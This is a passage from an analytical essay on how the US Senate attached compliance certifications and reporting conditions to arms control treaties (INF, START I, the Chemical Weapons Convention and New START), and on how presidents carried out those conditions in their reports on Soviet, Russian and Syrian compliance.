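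Symms, the Idaho Republican who had urged Reagan in 1985 to harden his findings on the ABM Treaty, proposed an amendment to stop the INF Treaty from taking effect until the president certified that the Soviet Union was complying with several older agreements. Senators voted on the amendment in five parts on 20 May 1988. The timetable recorded by the Senate's executive clerk allowed one hour of debate before the first vote, with the other four to follow at once (Hackett 1988). Senator Richard Lugar, also a Republican, moved to table the parts, which would kill them without a direct vote.

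The certifications that Symms wanted conflicted with Reagan's own reports. The first part of Symms's proposal concerned the ABM Treaty, and the Senate tabled it by 85 votes to 11, according to Voteview (1988), a database of congressional roll calls. The administration had been reporting since at least 1985 that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated that treaty. Reagan could not have certified compliance until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar, and six months after the vote he was still telling Congress that the Soviets had not done so.

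The second part concerned the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. The administration had found that Soviet underground tests had done this many times. A president might have certified compliance after a few tests that spread no debris abroad, or might have thought that the earlier leaks ruled out certification. The Senate tabled this part by 87 to 10, according to Voteview.

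The part on treaties against biological and chemical warfare, which lost by 86 to 11 in Voteview's record, could have delayed the INF Treaty the longest. In 1987 the administration judged that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological weapons programme, and American officials still held that view of Russia in 2005. A president who took the certification seriously might therefore have waited at least 17 years to bring a missile treaty into force because of concerns about biological weapons.

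The last part would have required Reagan to certify Soviet compliance with SALT II, even though the United States had deliberately exceeded the agreement's limits 18 months earlier. The administration had also found that the Soviet Union was violating the agreement by deploying a second new type of long-range missile when only one was allowed. The Senate tabled this part 89 to 8, the widest margin of the four, according to Voteview.

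Symms had some grounds for thinking he was only holding Reagan to his word. In the 1987 directive, Reagan had called compliance with past commitments "an essential prerequisite for further arms control agreements". Ten months later, Reagan signed the INF Treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing. He continued to apply the principle to other negotiations, and told Congress in December 1988 that the radar made it impossible to conclude START.

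On 23 May the Senate considered an amendment from Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican who led the opposition to the treaty. It would have stopped the two countries from exchanging instruments of ratification until the president certified that Soviet figures on the SS-20 were accurate. The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads and the main reason for the treaty. Pell moved to table the amendment, and the Senate agreed 81 to 13, according to Voteview.

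This certification at least concerned the treaty under debate. The worry behind it appears in a Senate speech preserved in the CIA's *Messages from the President* (1988). A senator who opposed the treaty quoted an argument that any missiles the Soviet Union hid would deteriorate without test flights and become useless within ten years, while test flights would be easy to detect. The senator took this as an admission that the United States did not know how many SS-20s existed. That was a fair reading, and this uncertainty would have made the amendment hard to satisfy. Inspections of declared sites cannot find missiles hidden elsewhere, so a president could have certified that the figures matched what the United States had seen, but could hardly have certified that they were complete.

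Senator Gordon Humphrey of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to postpone the treaty until the president certified that NATO had enough supplies for at least fifteen days of conventional defence in Europe. It lost 73 to 8, according to Voteview. Helms tried again on 25 May, proposing a right to leave the treaty if the other side gave false or misleading information. His proposal lost 89 to 9, also according to Voteview.

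These votes are weaker evidence of senators' views on certifications in general than the margins suggest, because the Senate was still considering the text of the treaty and had not yet reached the resolution of ratification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*, changes to the text would have required new negotiations with the Soviet Union. Opponents failed ten times to amend it and never won more than 26 votes. A senator who favored a certification could still have refused to reopen the treaty to get one, particularly one that Reagan could not give. The Senate later required certifications from the president alone for the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START, and the presidents were able to sign the ones they needed.

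The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5, according to Voteview. The five opponents were Helms, Humphrey, Symms, Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, and Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Thirteen senators had wanted the treaty to wait for a certification about SS-20s. At least six of them voted for it without that certification, even if the thirteen included all five opponents and the two senators who missed the final vote.

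The most disputed term of the resolution, the condition on treaty interpretation, requires no certification or compliance report. On the day of the vote, Reagan said he doubted the constitutionality of "some provisions", particularly those on interpretation (Reagan Library, 1988). His June objection, also in the Reagan Library, concerned only the interpretation condition. He made his first report to Congress on Soviet compliance with the INF Treaty under the 1985 law.

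### The first findings on the INF Treaty

That first account came on 2 December 1988, six months after the treaty took effect. The administration reported that the Soviet Union had violated some of the treaty's provisions, and that the two governments had resolved these cases to American satisfaction or were resolving them. Reagan told Congress that the treaty was achieving its goal of eliminating a whole class of missiles "under conditions of strict verification".

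In the same report, the administration repeated its 1987 findings of violations or probable violations of the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and several other agreements. Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union had corrected none of the activities listed in the previous report. The White House reserved the right to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend or end the ABM Treaty.

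Officials used the word "violation" both for disputes they expected to settle within months and for a radar they thought called the ABM Treaty into question. Counting violations would not have shown this difference. The INF disputes were also easier to fix, because most concerned notices, data and the handling of missiles that the Soviet Union was about to destroy anyway, and the treaty had set up the Special Verification Commission, where the two sides could discuss them.

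### START I and Condition Seven

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate consented to START I on 1 October 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved. The seventh condition of its resolution gave the president 180 days, until 30 March 1993, to submit an expanded compliance report in classified and unclassified form.

The president had to list and discuss all violations and probable violations of five agreements (the SALT I interim agreement, SALT II, and the ABM, INF and START treaties) and explain how each case had ended. He also had to list and discuss the actions that complied with these agreements, and compare the military significance of the two lists.

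Hafemeister was one of two staff members who handled arms control for the committee's Democratic majority when the condition was written. He recalls a committee divided between those who thought arms control made the future more predictable and those who, like Helms, expected the Soviet Union to cheat on a massive scale. The staff wanted the executive branch to settle the question with a serious analysis. The committee nevertheless stated in its explanation of the condition that arms control with Moscow had, on balance, paved the way for START's reductions.

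The comparison was new and slightly awkward. Complying with most of a treaty does not legally excuse breaking the rest. A country that destroys 1,800 missiles and hides 70 has still violated its obligations, even though its rival may be much safer militarily than before. The annual reports dealt mainly with whether countries had met their legal obligations, while Condition Seven concerned the military effect.

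The report arrived in March 1993, two months into Clinton's presidency. It had one page of introduction, 11 pages on violations, 2.3 on compliance and 1.3 comparing the two. The imbalance was greater in the section on the INF Treaty, where Hafemeister counted four pages on violations, a fifth of a page on compliance and another fifth comparing them.

Two of the report's six INF violations were the missiles left at a base and the x-ray dispute. The other four were at least as mundane:

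- Soviet crews had carried missiles on their launchers while moving them between sites, which the treaty did not allow. Moscow had itself notified Washington of nearly 200 such journeys, and it changed the practice after talks in the Special Verification Commission.
- The data that the Soviet Union supplied in the summer of 1988 contained errors, which it corrected.
- Soviet forces had moved training launchers without notice. The two sides disagreed about whether the treaty required notice, and Moscow later agreed to give it.
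- Crews had briefly parked SS-20s and launchers just outside two sites where they were due to destroy missiles by launching them. The remedy was to redraw the boundaries of the sites.

Hafemeister blames most of this on sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, at a time when a decaying state was trying to carry out a complicated treaty. He also thinks these troubles affected the next treaty, START. Its negotiators spelled out far more in advance, and the text grew to 280 pages.

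### The missiles in Eastern Europe

The seventh case, which the report classed as a probable violation, is harder to dismiss. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had them, and the three countries held 72 in total.

Whether this broke the treaty depended on how to read each party's promise to eliminate "its" missiles, since these now belonged to governments that had never joined the treaty. American officials reasoned that because the treaty required the parties to destroy all existing missiles and banned them from making new ones, it also banned them from giving missiles away after signature. The Soviet Union replied that it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force, which did not rule out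 a transfer during the six months between signature and entry into force.

In a special report to Congress in September 1991, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith by concealing what amounted to a programme of cooperation with its allies. Its finding of a probable violation was much narrower, covering only the Soviet Union's failure to follow the agreed procedures for eliminating re-entry vehicles (the parts of a missile that carry the warheads) once they were released from that programme.

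The Foreign Relations Committee thought the United States shared some blame. American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss a similar American arrangement, the Pershing I missiles that West Germany owned and controlled jointly with the United States. The administration told Senator Larry Pressler that it would keep pressing for the destruction of the SS-23s but would not delay START over them. The German and Czechoslovak governments had promised to destroy theirs, but Bulgaria had given conflicting answers.

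Helms had worried about hidden SS-20s. The 1993 report's INF findings did not include any, but the SS-23 case shows that his general concern was reasonable. The Soviet Union eliminated 239 declared SS-23s, and its allies held about 30 percent as many. The United States learned of the allies' missiles from an East German announcement almost two years after the treaty took effect. A president who had certified in 1988 that the Soviet figures covered every missile of the banned types would have been wrong, even if the figures were correct for the missiles that Moscow still owned.

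### What the report left out

On the other side of the comparison stood the missiles that the Soviet Union had destroyed. The last SS-20 went in May 1991 at the Kapustin Yar test range, where the American and Soviet team chiefs signed the inspection report together, as a photograph on the cover of Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows. The committee had already published the full count in its own report on START:

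| Type | Missiles eliminated | Launchers eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | 718 | 132 |
| SS-20 | 654 | 509 |
| SS-23 | 239 | 106 |
| SS-4 | 149 | 72 |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile) | 80 | 6 |
| SS-5 | 5 | none listed |
| Total as published | 1,846 | 825 |

The counts for each type of missile add up to 1,845, one fewer than the published total. Together the missiles could carry 3,154 warheads, compared with the 856 that the United States gave up.

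The 1993 report included none of these figures. It stated only that the Soviet Union had eliminated all its declared missiles and facilities under strict verification. Its comparison mostly discussed the SS-23s and ended with one sentence of judgement, that "on balance" the treaty's achievements had "strengthened western security". The report also dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the title the committee had given it.

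Hafemeister calls the result poor scholarship. He argues that the authors should have estimated what the eliminated warheads could have done to allied targets. He points out that the committee had used a suitable method in its report on START, an exchange model, which simulates a nuclear attack and counts the surviving forces. The committee ran the model with and without Soviet violations, and the difference between the two results directly measured how much the violations mattered. He suspects that the authors did not want to say anything so favourable about arms control.

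He had worked on the question that the report answered, and he judged the report partly by comparing it with his own committee's. The executive branch does not appear to have replied to him in public. Some of his complaints are stronger than others. Page counts prove little, because a disputed violation takes longer to explain than a destroyed missile. He also faults the report for leaving out "required information on inspections", but the condition never mentioned inspections. The committee asked for the numbers of inspections, and of missiles and launchers eliminated, only in the explanation that accompanied the condition. That explanation did not bind the president in the same way.

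The missing comparison is a much better complaint, because Condition Seven required one. A sentence about western security does not compare the military significance of six procedural violations, 72 undeclared missiles and 1,846 destroyed missiles. The committee wanted a president to weigh the destroyed missiles against the violations and put his name to the result, not just report how many the Soviet Union had destroyed. But Condition Seven did not make START's entry into force depend on his doing this properly.

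## What did the Senate require for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what came of it?

For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate required an annual report on many countries' compliance, whereas for START I it had asked for one expanded report on Soviet compliance. It also told the president what to do about any country that cheated. In these reports, the State Department has found Russia and Syria in noncompliance since 2018, and it later added Iran, Burma and Sudan. The United States imposed sanctions, pressed its case in public, and has remained in the convention. But no president appears to have requested an inspection of a suspect Russian or Syrian site, or to have asked the Senate to support staying in the convention, although the Senate had provided for both steps in 1997.

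The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit the declared sites. According to NTI, a research group on weapons threats, any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any location in another member's territory. The convention had 192 members by the end of 2023, so an American president has far more countries' conduct to judge than under a treaty with Moscow alone.

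### From one certification to a yearly account

A draft resolution from April 1996, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), included a certification about monitoring. An accompanying report was to show how American intelligence resources and the convention's provisions would together "ensure effective verification of compliance".

The 1997 resolution does not require the president to certify that verification would be effective. Such a certification would have been hard to reconcile with Condition 10, in which the U.S. Senate referred to the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. The resolution kept the passage about intelligence resources, but now gave their purpose only as "to monitor compliance". Senators now asked how good the monitoring was instead of asking the president to vouch for it. This was probably better, since a yes-or-no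 certification would have hidden the agencies' doubts.

The 1996 drafters were mainly worried about Russia. If the president found that Russia was not complying, they expected a written explanation, within 30 days, of why the United States should stay in the convention. In 1997 the Senate extended its concern to every member and went further, requiring the president to seek its support for staying if a violation continued for over a year.

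The Senate also declared in 1997 that the convention serves American interests "only if all State Parties are in strict compliance". Senators can't have meant this literally, because one missing form from a small country would then be enough to keep the convention from serving those interests. According to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2024), Tonga had still not submitted its initial declaration 20 years after it was due in July 2003.

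### Conditions 10 and 13

Condition 10 requires the president to report to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers by 1 January each year, in classified and unclassified versions. Intelligence agencies monitor certain countries for chemical weapons, and the president must certify each one that is complying. For each of the others, the report must describe the problem and assess its military significance. It must also list American efforts to start challenge inspections, publicise the country's conduct and arrange high-level meetings, and assess how the country responded.

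The Senate made it hard for a president to drop an accusation quietly. If the agencies stop watching a country that an earlier report covered, the country stays in the report until the president has certified its compliance two years in a row. If an intelligence official has publicly named a country as having or seeking chemical weapons, the president must also certify its compliance publicly. In 1990, George H. W. Bush's administration dropped its charge about Soviet nuclear tests without admitting any mistake. These clauses would have made a similar reversal more visible.

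The head of US intelligence must submit a separate yearly report stating the agencies' confidence in "each specific monitoring task", which is much more informative than Obama's single sentence on New START. A classified annex lists the money and other resources devoted to monitoring, so the intelligence committees can see if an administration moves them elsewhere. The report must also cover new agents missing from the convention's lists of controlled chemicals. The Senate was farsighted to ask for this, because the nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not on the lists at the time.

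At the quarterly briefings, the Senate expects to hear which compliance issues the United States will raise at OPCW meetings before it raises them, and to learn of any presidential finding of noncompliance within 30 days.

Under Condition 13, the president must respond to cheating if he or she determines that "persuasive information exists" that a member is keeping the capability to produce chemical weapons, is developing new agents, or is otherwise violating the convention in a way that threatens US national security. The president must then report to the Senate, urgently seek a challenge inspection and a meeting at the highest diplomatic level, and impose any sanctions that US law requires. If the president determines that the member is violating the convention, and not just that persuasive information exists, the United States must also seek sanctions from the UN Security Council. If the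 noncompliance continues for more than a year, the president must consult the Senate to obtain "a resolution of support for continued adherence to the Convention".

As with the Australia Group condition, the Senate did not say what would follow if it refused. A president who skips a step because it would endanger intelligence sources can explain this to the chairmen of the two intelligence committees, so the public might never learn the reason.

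### Certifications on export controls and industry

Two other conditions require yearly certifications that are not about the conduct of suspected violators. Under Condition 7, the president must certify that the Australia Group's export controls are still at least as effective as they were when the United States ratified the convention.

The Senate declared that the group's collapse or serious weakening would be "a fundamental change in circumstances", a phrase from international law for a change so great that it may justify leaving a treaty. The president would therefore have to seek a resolution of support at once, whereas Condition 13 requires this only after a year of noncompliance. On paper, a president would have to go to the Senate sooner over weaker export controls in an informal group than over a nerve agent attack by a member of the convention.

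Condition 9 requires the president to certify every year that limits on the most tightly controlled chemicals, those in the convention's Schedule 1, are not significantly harming the legitimate activities of US chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. The Senate set no consequence if the president fails to certify this, and the certification does not address the cost of paperwork or inspections. Other conditions protect companies' trade secrets and require search warrants when owners refuse to admit inspectors.

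### Russian tanks and the Armenian exception

Three weeks after approving the chemical convention, the Senate debated another compliance report. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, with separate limits for Europe's northern and southern edges, or flanks. Russia wanted more equipment in the south after fighting broke out in and around the Caucasus. Senator Gordon Smith, an Oregon Republican, told colleagues that Russia had signalled in 1994 that it would break the limits unless they were permanently relaxed, according to the Congressional Record (1997). American officials first insisted that Russia comply, then negotiated new limits that all 30 parties accepted.

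The Senate committee's resolution on this "flank agreement" required a special report on whether Armenia was complying and, if not, what the president had done about sanctions. Senators John Kerry and Paul Sarbanes proposed covering the other parties in the Caucasus too. Senator Christopher Dodd supported them and complained that the text assumed "Armenia and only Armenia" had broken the treaty. Another senator pointed to questions about Azerbaijan's weapons and warned that the treaty might look like a tool of one side. Condition 10 instead requires the president to apply one test to every country on the intelligence agencies' list, which makes it harder to single out an unpopular government.

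Condition 5 of the resolution also required a recurring report, which has continued after the treaty lost most of its practical value. In April 2025 the U.S. State Department (2025) promised a separate report under that condition on compliance during 2024, although Russia had already withdrawn from the treaty and the United States had suspended its own participation.

### The case against Russia

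The U.S. State Department (2017) listed Iran, Russia and Syria as countries it had not certified in compliance. The next year it made a stronger finding, certifying that Russia and Syria were in noncompliance (U.S. State Department, 2018). Condition 10 requires the president only to certify the countries that are complying and describe the problems with the rest, so the department had in effect added a third category for certified noncompliance.

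The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) based its finding on Russia on an attack in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, when someone used a military nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia. The report was due to Congress on 1 January, two months before the attack. Its title page is dated March, while the 2024 edition dates the finding to April. Had the department met the deadline, the Senate would not have seen the finding in a yearly report until 2019.

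Reports in this series are usually late. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2011) came out in August. The 2019 and 2025 reports are both dated 15 April, the statutory deadline for the general compliance report. The department seems to have replaced the Senate's deadline with this more convenient one.

The public evidence on Salisbury was fairly strong. The OPCW confirmed British analysts' identification of the substance as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that the Soviet Union developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Britain identified Russian military intelligence officers and released video of them. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in August 2020, German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok agent, and the OPCW confirmed their results. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

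The laboratories could establish what the poison was, but not who had used it. To determine who was responsible, the State Department relied on the British identifications and on evidence that Russia's security service had followed Navalny. Russia had declared almost 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and finished destroying its declared stockpile of the most dangerous weapons in September 2017. The department inferred from the later poisonings that the declaration was incomplete and that Russia had an undeclared weapons programme. The poisonings are good evidence that some undeclared agent existed, but much weaker evidence of how much Russia kept.

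In the 2024 report, the department also accused Russia of using tear gas as a weapon in Ukraine, which the convention forbids. Some of the best evidence came from Russian sources. In May 2023, state television interviewed a soldier who described using gas to drive Ukrainians out of their positions, and showed drone footage of a grenade falling into a trench. That December, a Russian naval infantry brigade wrote online about a "radical change in tactics" that involved dropping gas grenades. The United States and six allies asked Russia to explain the broadcast, and Russia called the soldiers' statements a misunderstanding.

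The department was more careful about chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In April 2024 it reported only that it was concerned about claims that Russia had used chloropicrin. In May it determined that the claims were true, according to SSPC's *Russia Spreads Disinformation to Cover Up Its Use of Chemical Weapons*. The United States (2025) later told the OPCW's Executive Council that an American laboratory had found chloropicrin and tear gas in a mask filter from an attack in November 2024, and that Dutch and German findings agreed with its assessment. Russia sent the OPCW about 40 notes over three years accusing Ukraine of using chemical agents, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026).

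### The case against Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American military action after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The State Department assesses that Bashar al-Assad's government then used chemical weapons more than 50 times from 2014 to 2019. Yet the 2017 report listed Syria among the countries whose compliance the United States could not certify, and the United States did not find Syria noncompliant until 2018. "Not certified" can therefore sound like mild doubt even when a government has used chemical weapons on people for years.

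Independent investigators confirmed part of the American count. By January 2023 the OPCW and an earlier joint body with the United Nations had attributed nine attacks to Assad's forces. In the ninth, a helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018 and killed 43 people whom investigators could name. For the other 40 or so attacks, readers of the unclassified report mostly have to trust the American assessment.

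The department also found that Syria had hidden part of its programme. The OPCW had been trying since 2014 to fill gaps in Syria's declaration, and for most of 2023 Syria kept the full inspection team out by refusing a visa to its main technical expert. Samples inspectors collected that April contained signs of several undeclared warfare agents.

Events after Assad's overthrow in December 2024 supported the charge. The new government agreed to cooperate. Adedeji Ebo, a UN disarmament official, told the Security Council in March 2026 that more than a hundred undeclared sites might have been part of the old programme, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). In September the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*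 (2026). Inspectors had verified by 2014 that Assad's declared stockpile was destroyed, so he had very probably hidden these bombs.

### How much of Condition 13 did presidents carry out?

| Step in Condition 13 | Russia | Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the Senate | Yearly reports finding noncompliance from 2018 | Yearly reports finding noncompliance from 2018 |
| Urgent challenge inspection | None mentioned in the 2024 report | None mentioned in the 2024 report; OPCW teams were already investigating |
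| Meeting at the highest level | None mentioned for 2023; written questions with six allies | None mentioned for 2023; statements at OPCW meetings |
| Sanctions under US law | Yes, and still in force in the 2024 report | Yes, on many people and organisations |
| UN Security Council sanctions | None mentioned in the 2024 report | The United States co-sponsored an OPCW decision in 2023 urging the council to act |
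| Senate resolution of support after a year | No sign of a request | No sign of a request |

The absence of a challenge inspection is significant because Condition 10 requires the report to list any steps towards one. The department said in 2024 that it usually prefers to try diplomacy before requesting inspections. That is sensible for a dispute over paperwork, but harder to reconcile with the Senate's instruction to seek an inspection "on an urgent basis" once a president finds persuasive evidence of a serious violation. An inspection would also have been difficult in practice, because inspectors need to know where to look, and a visit that found nothing would have strengthened Russia's case.

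Diplomacy did not always happen either. The department certified Iran's noncompliance in November 2018, but the two governments had last discussed Iran's compliance directly in 2004. In July 2026 the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported that Moscow and Washington had still not resumed their dialogue at the OPCW (Fenin, *Химические оппоненты*, 2026).

A president could argue, though weakly, that Condition 13 never applied. The State Department reports its noncompliance findings under Condition 10, while Condition 13 depends on a separate presidential determination, and no president appears to have published one about Russia or Syria. But a government that reports an undeclared Russian weapons programme has already concluded that persuasive information about one exists.

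If the 2018 findings did count, the year ended in the spring of 2019, during Trump's first term. The findings still stood throughout Joe Biden's four years as president, which began in 2021. Biden had argued in 1989 that such conditions have the force of domestic law, but he does not appear to have asked the Senate for a resolution, and senators do not appear to have insisted on one.

Sudan may have raised the question again. On 24 April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan had used chemical weapons in 2024, according to *Imposing Measures On Sudan For Its Use Of Chemical Weapons* (Bruce, 2025). The State Department told Congress 28 days later and added a finding of noncompliance to that year's report. Sudan set up a committee to investigate, but by March 2026, a month before the determination was a year old, it had not released the results, according to the UK government's *Statement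 to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

### Why the United States stayed

Leaving the convention would have gained the United States little militarily. It did not want to build new chemical weapons, and a 1985 law had ordered the destruction of its old ones years before the Senate approved the convention. It finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023.

The United States would also have lost its place in the OPCW, where it was pressing its accusations against Russia and Syria. In November 2023 members voted Russia off the OPCW's Executive Council for the first time. At the same conference they adopted an American-backed decision that, for the first time in the OPCW's history, recommended collective measures against a country. The measures against Syria included steps to block transfers of certain chemicals and equipment. A country outside the convention could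 still have accused Russia and Syria, but could not have voted on either matter or requested a challenge inspection.

The number of members matters too. If one side of a two-party treaty cheats, the other may have little reason to keep complying. But most members of the chemical convention were not on the American list of violators, and an American exit would have weakened the ban on all of them without penalizing Moscow. Even the Trump administration, which took the United States out of the World Health Organization in 2026, kept it in the OPCW.

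### Were the reports worth having?

The argument for the reports is that they put dated accusations on record, with reasons others can check. When inspectors got better access in Syria, their findings supported the charge that it had hidden weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Issues for Syria's Chemical Weapons and Nuclear Weapons Programs* cites reports required by Congress and reports by international organisations as evidence of Assad's noncompliance. The yearly grades also show how American judgements changed, which isolated speeches would not.

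In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (2020), the Federation of American Scientists questioned how much evidence the department publishes in its general compliance report. That criticism fits some sections of the chemical reports better than others. The sections on Russia and Syria contain plenty of evidence, although the best of it came from the OPCW, European laboratories and Russian television. The section on China contains much less. The department cites Chinese military scientists' interest in fentanyl and research on toxins, and concludes only that it cannot certify compliance.

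The stronger objection is that the findings did not stop anyone. The 2018 finding against Russia was followed by the Navalny poisoning, and then by the use of tear gas and later chloropicrin in Ukraine. Syria began to cooperate because rebels overthrew its government. American diplomats told the OPCW in 2025 that users of chemical weapons "do not stop unless there are real consequences", and pointed to sanctions under US law. But Russia had already been under such sanctions for years, and they had not stopped it either.

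The reports therefore provided a useful record but did little to deter violations. Condition 13 was meant to create pressure to comply, but its most demanding steps depended on a president choosing to start them and on senators noticing if the president did not.

Condition 10 also doesn't cover whether the United States is supporting the inspectors, which now matters a good deal. In 2023 American diplomats were urging other OPCW members to pay their overdue contributions. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of Syria's remaining chemical munitions.

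## What did the Senate require for New START, and what did presidents report?

With New START, the Senate returned to judging one country's conduct. Its December 2010 resolution required two yearly certifications, one on American monitoring and one on Russian compliance. From 2023 the State Department could no longer certify Russian compliance. The United States remained a party until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, because the Senate had not made American participation depend on either certification.

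The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had seven years to meet these limits. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry more.

### The terms on compliance

Five terms in the resolution dealt directly with Russian compliance, and four of them were binding. Condition 1 applied if the president found a violation that threatened national security. The president then had to consult the Senate, seek a meeting with Russia and submit a report explaining, among other things, how the United States would offset the harm. The Foreign Relations Committee modelled this condition on the Senate's 1996 resolution on START II, a treaty that never took effect. The committee did not expect Russia to trigger the condition, which had no one-year deadline like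 the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Condition 4 required the president to inform two Senate committees immediately if the president determined, after consulting the director of national intelligence, that Russia intended to break out of the treaty's limits. The committees could then consider whether the United States should withdraw. Because this duty depended on a finding about Russian intentions, a president who saw Russia exceed the warhead limit by a few, but doubted that it planned to go much further, would have had nothing to report under Condition 4.

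Condition 10 required the president to report each year, either certifying Russian compliance or discussing any noncompliance in detail. The president also had to describe both sides' reductions and assess whether a strategic imbalance endangered the United States. The report had to cover telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests, and the methods each side used to disable old launchers and bombers. The committee wanted to watch those methods closely because the treaty let each country devise new ones and use them before the other was satisfied with them.

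John McCain, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, had asked instead for a yearly report on how confident the United States was in Russian compliance. Such a report would have been more informative, because confidence can fall a long way before a president has to stop certifying compliance. McCain voted against the treaty.

In Declaration 6, the Senate stated that New START would remain in American interests "only to the extent" that Russia strictly complied, according to the Congressional Record. Senators also expected their quarterly briefings to cover the problems American diplomats planned to raise in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two countries discussed how the treaty was working.

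Senators tightened Condition 2, the clause on monitoring, before the treaty reached the floor. A draft from September 2010 required one certification within 90 days after the treaty took effect, when the United States would already have been bound. On 16 September the Foreign Relations Committee adopted a substitute from Richard Lugar, its senior Republican, that made ratification depend on the certification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Approves New START*. The approved text, the U.S. Senate's *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, required the president to certify before the treaty took effect and every year afterwards. The president also had to certify that the United States would have "timely warning" of any Russian preparation to break out of the treaty's limits.

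The full Senate left these four conditions unchanged and added four others, on modernising American nuclear forces, tactical nuclear weapons, two nuclear facilities and missile defence. Senators who still had doubts in December apparently worried more about American forces than about how the president would report on Russia's.

### From the president to an under secretary

Obama made the first certification on 2 February 2011, three days before the treaty took effect. His assurance, in the message the White House published, was one sentence covering both effective monitoring and timely warning of breakout. The Senate had not asked for evidence with the first certification, but it required each later one to come with a report on how the United States would use its satellites, other sensors and analysts to monitor Russia.

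Obama (2011) delegated the later certifications in *Presidential Memorandum*, which told the secretary of state to make them each year and the director of national intelligence to write the accompanying report. Six weeks later, in *Delegation by the Secretary of State to the Under Secretary*, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton (2012) delegated the certification and the annual report to the under secretary for arms control.

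By June 2012 Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty, was acting under secretary, so the conflict of interest that Ford had warned of in 2009 arose here too. Intelligence officials wrote the report on monitoring, which gave some protection against this. But the Senate had asked for the president's own assurance, and a mistaken assurance harms a president much less if an under secretary signed it.

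### The annual reports

The treaty worked well at first. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Implementation of the New START Treaty, and Related Matters* (2012), Gottemoeller testified that each country had carried out all 18 of its inspections in the first year and that the two had exchanged more than 2,500 notifications about changes in their forces. American inspectors could confirm the exact number of warheads on a Russian missile chosen at random, which START I had not allowed. Russia had also shown them its new RS-24 mobile missile for the first time.

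John Kerry, the committee's chairman, said at the same hearing that the promise of such a review was an important reason two Republicans, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, were willing to support the treaty. Both voted for it. So the prospect of later oversight helped win support, although the treaty passed with six more votes than it needed.

The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* criticized the first annual report, dated 31 January 2012, for not including telemetry exchanges. Heritage also noted that Paula DeSutter, a former assistant secretary of state for verification, had called America's national technical means "broken" in July 2010. If she was right, Obama's certification seven months later relied heavily on the treaty's inspections and data to make up for weak satellites and sensors.

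| Annual report | What the State Department reported about Russia | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2012 | First report on the treaty | Both sides carried out all 18 in the first year |
| 2013 to 2020 | No sign that it refused to certify compliance | Routine until March 2020 |
| 2021 | Did not mention that inspections had stopped | None after March 2020, by mutual agreement |
| 2022 | Certified compliance | None |
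| 31 January 2023 | Could not certify compliance | None; Russia had resisted resuming them |
| 2024 | Found that Russia had failed to allow inspections in 2023 | None |
| 17 January 2025 | Could not certify compliance; five findings of noncompliance and a concern about warheads | None |
| Due 31 January 2026 | No sign of a published report | None |

The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 2021, with inspections still paused, they extended the treaty for five years.

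Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, written for the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, complained that the 2021 report did not mention the pause in inspections. He also found it hard to believe that the 2022 report could certify Russian compliance without inspections. His first complaint is stronger, because Condition 10 required an assessment of how the treaty's transparency measures were operating. The 2022 certification is easier to defend, because Russia had not broken the treaty by agreeing to a pause and was still supplying data and notifications. But the department was certifying compliance on less evidence than before, and readers could not have learned this from the certification alone.

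### The finding of January 2023

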